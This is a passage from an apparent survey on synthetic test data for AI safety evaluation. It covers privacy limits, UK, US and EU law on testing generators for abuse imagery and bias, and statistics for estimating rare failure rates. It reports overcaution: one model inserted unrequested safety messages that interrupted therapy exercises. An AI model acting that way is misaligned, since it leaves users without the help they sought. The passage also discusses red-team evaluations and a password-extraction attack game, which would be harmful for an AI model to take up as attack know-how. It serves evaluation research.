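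Developers usually meet the definition by capping each person's influence on the generator and adding random noise. The guarantee then holds whatever anyone later does with the output. However, the ε values of separate releases add up, so two releases with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of 2. A guarantee that covers single messages also gives weaker protection to a user who sent many. If a chatbot user sent 40 messages and the developer set ε to 0.1 per message, the ε for that user is 4, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 55.

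Adding noise to protect privacy obscures rare kinds of records more than common ones. In a set of 10,000 helpline conversations, each from a different person, 5,000 might mention anxiety and three might use a private code for self-harm. A standard technique adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count, so with ε at 0.1, both counts will typically be off by about 10. That hardly affects the count of 5,000, but it is more than three times the smaller count.

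Better algorithms can reduce the noise, but the definition of differential privacy still limits what a generator can learn. If k people's records contain a pattern, those records together can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε), again taking δ as zero. Suppose a generator trained without the three coded conversations would have a 1% chance of producing such a code. With ε at 0.1, training on them can raise the chance to at most 1.35%. With ε at 1, the limit is about 20%, but it would be 2.7% if only one person had used the code. Stronger protection for these people therefore means that a generator can learn less from their conversations, which are the ones a stress test most needs.

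The developer can still get the edge case from another source, because differential privacy restricts only the information that comes out of the protected file. For example, a clinician who knows from published work that some patients use private codes can include that in the generator's instructions.

### A fuzzer guided by a discriminator

Plein, Turcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Realistic Test Data without Breaking Privacy*, tried to produce test data without giving the generator access to the real records. They adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data, a discriminator learns to distinguish it from real data, and the two improve by competing. They argue that GANs that closely imitate the original data are vulnerable to membership inference, so they replaced the generator with a fuzzer, a program that produces random inputs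 according to a written specification.

Their method works on tables of data:

1. A person writes a specification of the columns and permitted values. A simple one might list an age, a job and an income, and require the age to be under 70.
2. The fuzzer, called Fandango, fills a table with random rows that follow the specification.
3. The team trains a discriminator to separate these rows from the private ones. They used a decision tree, which sorts records by asking a series of questions about them. At first it was right 96% to 98% of the time.
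4. Fandango alters and recombines its rows, keeps those that the tree mistakes for originals, and starts the next round from them.
5. When the tree's accuracy falls to about 50%, the team trains a new one on the originals and the improved synthetic rows, and the search resumes.

Plein and colleagues tried this on four public datasets of 1,338 to about 32,600 rows. They trained prediction models on the real or synthetic version of each dataset and tested them on either version. The table gives the best score they reported for each combination. For insurance, the score is R², the share of the variation in charges that the model explains. For the other datasets, it is the percentage of correct predictions.

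| What the model predicts | Trained and tested on real data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance charges | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Whether a person's income is high | 85% | 76% | 62% |
| Loan status | 93% | 78% | 57% |
| Whether a bank customer takes a term deposit | 91% | 90% | 58% |

Plein and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets can be as useful as the originals. The insurance result gives this some support, since a model that had learned nothing would score about zero. The other three results are weaker evidence, because one answer is much more common in each dataset. About three quarters of the people in the income data have the lower income, about 78% of the loans belong to the larger class, and about 88% of the bank's customers took no deposit. A program that always gave the more common answer would score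 within two percentage points of the best model trained on synthetic data.

The last column matters most for stress testing because a developer with a synthetic test set will usually be testing a model trained on real data. The best bank model was correct about 91% of the time on real customers. On synthetic customers, no model trained on real customers was correct more than 58% of the time. A developer who saw only the synthetic result might have rejected a model that worked on real customers.

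There is even less evidence on privacy. Plein and colleagues checked that no generated row was identical to an original, but they did not run a membership inference attack. Information from the private rows does reach the synthetic set, because the decision tree is trained on those rows and its classifications guide the fuzzer, although the paper says the design prevents any flow of data from the originals. Plein and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a discriminator that accepts only the originals would lead the fuzzer to reproduce them. A decision tree can come close to this for unusual people, because it can keep splitting the data until only one person fits the description.

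The synthetic tables differed more from the originals than many GAN outputs do. Plein and colleagues measured the difference by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Their distances ranged from 0.11 to 0.61, compared with 0.03 to 0.25 for several GAN-based methods in an earlier survey. But even when the average distance is large, a few rows may be very close to real people's records.

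One remedy would be to train the discriminator with differential privacy. Everything the fuzzer then produced would have the same guarantee. However, each retraining would use up more of the privacy budget, and the discriminator would learn less about unusual records.

### Methods that need no private records

Generating data without the private records closes this leak, but few methods work this way. Of the 37 approaches reviewed by Tammisto and colleagues, only 14 needed no input or only random values. The others relied on the source code of the program under test or on an existing dataset. The datasets in the published experiments were often public, but a tester imitating a confidential government register would need the register itself.

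Handwritten rules were the most common method, used in 13 of the 37 approaches and in six of the nine that came closest to what the reviewers wanted. Rules keep private data out, but the synthetic data is only as realistic as the rule writer's knowledge allows.

Two of the 37 approaches could also keep a synthetic population up to date as people marry, move or die. Both came from a project to imitate Norway's national population register. The first, from 2019, learned from the register's test environment, where the data were artificial and statistically very different from the real population. To keep the data realistic, the second, from 2023, trained on 100 days of private production data, with retraining every quarter.

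### When the synthetic material is itself illegal

Child sexual abuse imagery can be illegal even when no real child appears in it. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, is already a crime in Britain. The main law, from 1978, covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, and a 2009 law covers certain other images.

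This makes it hard to test an image generator. When a tester asks for forbidden material, a refusal shows only that one attempt failed, and if the safeguard breaks, the tester has made an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

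Text can cause the same problem, because Britain also bans possession of any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. A synthetic chatbot reply containing such advice could be illegal to keep, even if it was made only to train a guard classifier to block similar replies.

### Authorised testers in Britain

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, so that they can check whether a model can produce prohibited material. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse imagery online, as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that testers could examine a model before its release.

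The act became law on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June, but those sections contain only the power to create the defence. Ministers must first draft regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. Until both steps are complete, the sections give developers no additional protection.

Besides images of children, the offences listed in section 112 cover extreme pornography, fake intimate pictures of adults, and written advice about abuse. In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, explains that the government widened an earlier proposal so that testers could also check whether a model gives advice on grooming.

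The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation and make breaching the conditions punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a group that is to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers whom the work may distress. These precautions are needed because the defence removes the tester's criminal liability, but the images are still just as harmful to see or leak.

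The scheme may not cover every part of a pipeline. The act defines technology testing as work done in the course of, or in connection with, finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. This covers testing an image generator, but a guard classifier only recognises abuse images, so generating images to test one might fall outside the definition. A developer could argue that "in connection with" covers this work, but few companies would want to risk prosecution on that argument.

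Two other parts of the act affect developers. Sections 72 to 74 create an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted for child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026, the official text still listed these sections as not in force. The testing power covers this offence, so an authorised tester could eventually be allowed to hold and study such a model. Section 99, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the subject's consent. That gives developers a legal reason to test their safeguards, although the separate defence for authorised testers still depends on regulations.

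### The position in the United States

American law gives more weight to whether an image shows a real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic computer-made images whose production harmed no child. Images of identifiable children and obscene images remained punishable, though a 1969 ruling protects the private possession of obscene material at home.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court applied these precedents to AI in *United States v. Anderegg*. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), the court held that the Constitution protects a person who privately possesses AI-generated abuse images at home, provided the images show no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Z. Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. Gullon-Scott argues that British law has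 no real counterpart to the ruling's constitutional reasoning.

The decision offers little protection to a company's safety team, because testers work on company servers and share their results with colleagues rather than possessing the images privately at home. They also can't be sure in advance that an image won't resemble a real child, especially if they don't know exactly what the model was trained on. Federal law provides a defence for someone who holds fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys or reports them. That defence suits a person who comes across such images by accident, but it would be of little use to a team that tries thousands of requests and keeps any illegal images as evidence.

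Once the regulations exist, a British tester will be able to seek formal permission, whereas an American tester would have to rely on arguments under *Anderegg* about where the images were, whom they showed and whether they were obscene. A company testing the same model in both countries would have to satisfy both sets of rules, and an image that is lawful to possess in an American home could still be illegal to possess in a British office.

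### Sensitive data for bias correction in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to consider synthetic data as an alternative before they use certain real data. A developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups differently. European data-protection law prohibits using such information, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and several other matters, unless an exception applies.

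Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and education, to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The first condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't serve this purpose effectively. The provider must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, delete them when the work is finished and record why other data wouldn't suffice.

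In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rule to a new Article 4a. Its draft would let more organisations use the exception, including developers of systems that aren't high-risk and companies that use AI systems made by others. It would also change "strictly necessary" to "necessary" but keep the condition about synthetic data. A company that wants to rely on the exception needs to check the current consolidated text to see which version applies.

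Whether synthetic data is sufficient depends on the kind of bias being tested. Invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name can show that a system reacts to names associated with an ethnic group. They work less well for indirect bias. Suppose the system penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common in one group for reasons the developer doesn't know about. In a synthetic dataset, the generator determines how common these gaps are in each group. Getting the proportions right requires real data, at least in the form of published statistics.

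This makes the first condition hard to apply. The most direct way to prove that a synthetic test misses a bias is to run the same test on real sensitive data, but the provider may not use that data until it has shown that the synthetic test is inadequate. The provider would probably have to base its argument on published research, or on real data that people had agreed to share.

### Synthetic therapy dialogues

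The case for synthetic data is strongest when testing on real people could hurt them. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* makes this case for AI therapists. Privacy law and ethics rules restrict access to real therapy transcripts, and few transcripts have the expert labels that a test needs. The researchers therefore built two synthetic collections. One has 3,000 conversations based on 500 invented cases and 20 types of trauma, and the other has 10,000 short exchanges with invented people who have post-traumatic stress disorder.

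They used 250 scenarios drawn from the 3,000 conversations to test four language models on prolonged exposure, a treatment in which patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory until it distresses them less. The therapist has to let the distress continue for a while, but three of the models often cut it short by telling the patient to breathe slowly or notice the room. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, treated a memory as a present emergency in 49 cases, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Such replies could have harmed a patient in a real session, but nobody was harmed in this test.

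The scores are less trustworthy than the individual failures. Three language models served as judges, and their average scores for therapeutic appropriateness ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. Only six scenarios involved an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm. For these, the appropriateness score of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is 0.72 in one of the paper's tables and 0.33 in another.

The researchers also used therapist-curated exercises to test the models on a second treatment, in which patients learn to question unhelpful thoughts. When they added mentions of self-harm to 29 of the exercises, Sonnet often inserted safety messages that interrupted the exercise, while Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 were almost unaffected. On prolonged exposure, Sonnet had done best and the other two had done badly. A developer therefore can't treat a model's pass on one treatment as evidence that it is safe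 in another.

The paper addresses the objection that language models are writing the tests for other language models. It replies that clinicians checked the conversations, that the scoring follows outside clinical standards, and that drug companies test compounds on cell cultures before giving them to people. The cell culture comparison is a fair argument for testing in stages, but drug companies can look up how often earlier results in cells held up in patients, while AI therapy has little comparable history.

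An earlier comparison by the same group found that synthetic and real therapy sessions were almost equally readable. One set scored 88.1 and the other 89.2, though it is unclear which scored higher. But the two sets differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked on the patient's distress. The paper calls this difference useful because it points to areas where AI systems fail. It does reveal a weakness in the generator, but it also means that a system is tested on sessions that unfold differently from real ones.

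The approach also did not avoid patient data completely. Developers who use the synthetic sets receive no patient transcripts, which improves privacy, but the researchers needed real sessions to make the comparison. They describe synthetic tests as "not a substitute for clinical trials" and want systems to pass these tests before any trial begins. For future tests, they suggest adding small samples of real transcripts with the patients' identities removed.

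## Theory: what a synthetic test can say about real failure rates

Developers who test a chatbot on invented patients still need to know how often it will fail with real ones. The answer depends on how common each kind of message is and how often the chatbot fails on it. If w_c is the share of production traffic in category c, and f_c is the failure rate within that category, the real failure rate R is

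R = Σ w_c · f_c

A stress set can provide estimates of f_c, but it contains no information about w_c because its designers choose how many examples of each category to include.

### How the mix of cases can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer is choosing between two chatbots and sorts messages into three categories. The stress set has equal numbers of each.

| Category | Share of stress set | Share of traffic | A fails | B fails |
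|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded references to self-harm | 33.3% | 0.01% | 40% | 20% |
| Open statements of distress | 33.3% | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary messages | 33.3% | 99.89% | 1% | 2% |
| **Overall, stress set** | | | **17%** | **9%** |
| **Overall, traffic** | | | **1.0%** | **2.0%** |

A fails almost twice as often as B on the stress set but half as often in traffic, because nearly all of its failure rate there (0.004% + 0.01% + 0.999%) comes from ordinary messages. If open statements of distress stayed ten times as common as coded references, the two categories together would have to reach about 14% of traffic before B had the lower overall rate.

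The order can't reverse if one system does better in every category, so developers should compare systems by category before averaging. They should also consider whether all failures matter equally. A failure on an ordinary message might mean sending a needless crisis script, while a failure on a coded message might leave someone in danger without help. If developers counted a coded failure as 500 times as bad as any other, B would do slightly better in traffic too.

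*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes the same problem with easy and hard questions: two models can look tied on a benchmark but differ clearly on the mix of questions that matters to its users. As one remedy, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing scores weighted by how people use the systems. Few safety tests are built for this, since testers often choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

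Correcting the mix removes only part of the error. If v_c is a category's share of the stress set and g_c is the failure rate on its synthetic examples, then

synthetic rate − real rate = Σ (v_c − w_c) · g_c + Σ w_c · (g_c − f_c)

The first sum is the error from the wrong mix, and the second is the error from examples that are easier or harder than real ones. In the second sum, errors in common categories matter most. If A really failed on 80% of coded messages instead of 40%, its overall rate would rise by only 0.004 percentage points, but if it failed on 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%, the overall rate would double. A good forecast therefore needs realistic ordinary messages, which designers of stress sets have little reason to write.

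### Importance weighting and its blind spot

Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving each synthetic result a weight. If p(x) is the probability of input x in traffic and q(x) is its probability in the stress set, the weight is p(x)/q(x), and

R = the average over the stress set of [p(x)/q(x)] · fail(x)

where fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the stress set above has 1,000 messages per category. A coded message gets a weight of 0.0003, an open statement of distress 0.003 and an ordinary message about 3. Chatbot A's 400 failures on coded messages then add up to 0.12, its 100 failures on open distress to 0.3, and its 10 failures on ordinary messages to about 30. Dividing the total by 3,000 gives the correct rate of 1.0%.

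But this estimate depends almost entirely on the ten ordinary failures. Ten failures in 1,000 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The other 2,000 messages may be excellent for finding faults, but they barely improve the estimate.

Nobody knows the exact probability of a free-text message, so developers have to estimate the weights from categories or other features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) adds the condition that every kind of input in the target data must also occur in the source data.

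Stress sets often fail that condition. Where the set has no examples, q(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no result to reweight. For example, reweighting a thousand open statements of distress can't show how a filter will handle distress expressed in a private code of shapes and colours. If a share u of traffic falls outside the set, the real failure rate could exceed the estimate from the covered part by as much as u. With 1% of traffic uncovered, that is one percentage point, or 100 times a target of one failure in 10,000.

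Thin coverage is easier to notice than a complete gap, because it gives a few examples enormous weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts scores on new benchmarks from old ones, treats extreme weights as a sign that the two sets of prompts barely overlap. In a simulated example in *OTROPE* (2026), estimates that relied on such weights performed poorly once the overlap became weak. With a complete gap, there is no example to receive an extreme weight. Correct weights would then average less than 1, but analysts often rescale weights to average exactly 1, which hides the gap.

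### Why realism gives such weak guarantees

A developer who can't estimate the weights might try to show that the synthetic inputs are so close to real ones that no correction is necessary. The usual measure for such an argument is the total variation distance, which *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event A:

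TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

The event can be that the system fails on the input, so for any system, the real and synthetic failure rates differ by at most the total variation distance.

A developer can find a lower bound on that distance by training a detector to tell real inputs from synthetic ones. Suppose it labels 60% of synthetic inputs and 40% of real ones as synthetic. Being labeled synthetic is an event whose probability differs by 0.2 between the two distributions, so the distance is at least 0.2. In general, the distance is at least 2a − 1, where a is the detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and synthetic inputs (60% in this example). *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) used this result to audit synthetic data.

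A distance of 0.2 is too large to guarantee a low failure rate, because a system that never failed on the synthetic inputs could still fail on 20% of real ones. To guarantee a rate below one in 10,000, the distance would have to be under 0.0001, and then even the best detector would be right at most 50.005% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance would take roughly 400 million examples, half of them real. With that many real examples, the developer could measure the failure rate directly.

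A weak detector proves little about the distance between synthetic and real data, because its accuracy sets only a minimum that a better detector might raise. Similarly, a realism win rate near 50% shows only that one judge could not tell them apart.

Still, a large distance doesn't make a test worthless. A detector may be able to tell synthetic messages from real ones by their punctuation or length, even if those differences have no effect on failures. In the three-category example, the distance between the stress set and traffic is 0.67, but A's failure rate changed by only 16 percentage points and B's by seven. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) found something similar with images. Its bound was above 0.5 in every setting, too loose to guarantee anything, but synthetic anomalies still helped to choose between detectors.

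Guaranteeing the ranking of two systems is harder than guaranteeing one system's failure rate, because one rate may rise from synthetic to real data while the other falls. The gap between their rates on the synthetic test must exceed twice the distance between the synthetic and real distributions. If that distance is 0.2, the gap must be more than 40 percentage points.

### What a test without failures shows

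If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

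*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 trials per model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures a day in a service that handles a million messages a day.

The trials must also be independent, and variants of the same seed often aren't. If 10,000 requests come from 200 seeds and all the variants of a seed pass or fail together, the test effectively contains 200 trials, and the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 0.03%. The limit also grows by a quarter if the judge misses a fifth of all failures.

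Even a perfect calculation applies only to the distribution that supplied the examples. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be confident about the next request from the same generator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that applying the result to a deployed system requires a further assumption linking the test distribution to the deployed one, and that more trials can't replace this assumption. The paper compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The two collections differed from each other about as much as from the real queries. This comparison doesn't show how much they differ from real attacks, for which there is no known large public collection, according to the paper.

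More efficient sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a copy of the target model to make harmful replies more common, samples from the copy and reweights the results. For a given query, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two other methods on small models. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output and then reweighting them worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both worked better than plain sampling.

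In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a separate language model. It keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates similar ones and repeats the process, then multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For example, if each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and 40% of the final prompts cross the threshold for failure, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. The team used this method to study replies that run far too long or repeat themselves, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. But the estimated probabilities for the same target model changed when a different language model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the results don't estimate how common a behaviour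 is in deployment.

### Correcting a large synthetic test with a small real one

A developer with some real inputs can measure the gap instead of assuming it away. One way is to make a synthetic twin of each real input, run the system on both and add the average difference to the result of a much larger synthetic test:

corrected rate = synthetic failure rate + average of (real result − twin's result)

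Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system fails on 12% of 10,000 synthetic messages. The developer also has 200 real messages with twins, and the system fails on 20 of the real ones and 26 of the twins. The average difference is −3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 9%. How much the synthetic data help depends on whether the failures occur in the same pairs:

| | Twins match well | Twins match poorly |
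|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 19 | 8 |
| Only the real message fails | 1 | 12 |
| Only the twin fails | 7 | 18 |
| Neither fails | 173 | 162 |
| Corrected rate, with 95% margin of error | 9% ± 2.8 points | 9% ± 5.4 points |

The 200 real messages alone would give an estimate of 10% ± 4.2 points. Adding good synthetic twins makes that estimate as precise as one from about 440 real messages, but adding poor twins makes it less precise.

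This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced to combine a few true labels with many machine predictions. In all of that paper's applications, confidence intervals computed by treating the predictions as true labels did not contain the true value.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the idea to robots that pick up objects and put them down. They tested each robot controller on about 120 real objects and on digital copies of them, then repeatedly drew 60 real trials and added hundreds of simulations of other objects. For one controller, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the average confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, equivalent to reducing the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a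 second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the team removed the hardest starting position for the second controller, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations gave no benefit.

The guarantee requires the real and simulated cases to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because nobody had thousands of real objects with matching digital models. They took the extra objects from a simulation library and removed those with no counterpart in the real set.

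*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) generates each synthetic text example from a particular real one, so that the two tend to vary together. Its estimator uses the labelled examples to set the weight given to the synthetic data. If the synthetic data are uninformative, including them does no harm, at least in large samples. Simply pooling real and synthetic examples can bias the result badly.

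Making twins requires real inputs, so these methods don't help developers who can't legally access them. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead uses earlier tasks to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. A company could use the gaps from previous tests to correct the results of a new test that has only synthetic data, provided the new task resembles the old ones. A real sample can also be unrepresentative, for example if it comes only from users who agreed to share their conversations. The correction then applies to those users but may not apply to anyone else.

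A correction based on a small sample of real messages does not work for very rare failures. A sample of 200 will almost never include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages. Even if every real message and its twin gave the same result, the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement would be about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

When a test is too small to contain a failure, a developer can look at how close the system came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a p of one in a million.

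They convert p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that one query in n should exceed. On the original scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst 1% of queries have probabilities above 10⁻⁸ and the worst 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. So even if a test of 1,000 queries showed no failures, the forecast would be that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 will cause a failure about one time in ten.

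The overall risk of failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to fail. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability of at least one failure among n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a one in 50,000 chance of failing, this is about 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, using four Claude models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average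 error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

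In all of these experiments, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same generator. The results therefore show that the method can often extrapolate from hundreds of synthetic queries to tens of thousands, but they provide no evidence that it can do so from synthetic queries to real ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast may be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the other inputs. In their example, a model had to keep a password secret, and unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They also proved that two distributions can be very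 close by common measures of average difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

They then tried the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. The test was demanding because Jones and colleagues used more prompts, at least 100. The forecast can also be too high. On several other measures from the same collection, including reply length, the highest scores approached a ceiling that the line did not account for.

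Such errors can occur even when the fit to the test data is good. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer, with and without random noise in a model's input. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise this measure by 0.28, and a standard test detected no problem with the fit. The difference shrank to 0.009 when 30,000 prompts were used.

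Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Earlier attempts had produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The training can also account for differences between test and deployment inputs, but only if the developer has samples of both.

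## Experiments that run the same systems on synthetic and real tests

Researchers need experiments to measure how much a synthetic test actually misleads developers, because theory can only show how much it could. In a paired comparison, they run the same systems on a real test and a synthetic one and keep everything else the same, so any difference in the results comes from the tests or from chance.

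Researchers compare the two tests on difficulty, measured by the gap between their average scores, and on rank agreement, which is how closely they agree on the order of the systems. Rank agreement matters more to a developer choosing between systems. A synthetic test that is much too easy can still rank the systems correctly, and matching the real test's average difficulty doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, for instance because the mix of cases may differ.

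### Two measures of rank agreement

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares each system's position on the two tests. If n systems take both tests and d is the difference between a system's two positions, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of systems. If C pairs finish in the same order on both tests and D pairs finish in opposite orders, with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

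Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both equal 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If five systems finish in the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8. Some studies also report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

A good synthetic test can still have a low correlation with a real one. Two systems of nearly equal ability can swap ranks between two samples of the same real test, so rankings from small tests can differ by chance. A high correlation can also mislead, because almost any test will separate a tiny model from a very large one, while developers usually have to choose between systems that are closer in ability.

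### Model-written questions tend to be easier

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo worked from the same kind of Wikipedia passages as the human writers but struggled with their instructions, so the team redesigned the prompts over several rounds. In the final samples, one researcher judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines.

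Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human and generated items side by side. In five of six categories, they preferred the generated item more often. The team kept only valid generated questions and gave the human and generated versions of each test to five models. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the model's words overlap with the reference answer.

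| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated version, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The main exception was Llama's score on a stricter CondaQA measure, which gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and three edited versions of it. Llama scored 36.4% on the generated version and 51.2% on the real one.

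Part of the DROP gap probably arose because the original's writers had to produce questions that an early reading model could not answer, a condition Gill and colleagues did not impose on GPT-4 Turbo. They also dropped generated questions if fewer than two of three people agreed on the answer, which may have removed some of the harder ones. Still, reviewers preferred the generated items because they followed the guidelines more closely, even though they were easier for the models. Someone who checks a stress set by reading it could make the same judgment and miss that the set is easier.

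A similar gap appears with questions that people asked working software. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented systems, which search a document collection and pass the most relevant passages to a language model to write an answer. Two of the four collections came with questions that people had asked an internal assistant at Pega, a software company. GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions for each collection from a sample of its documents.

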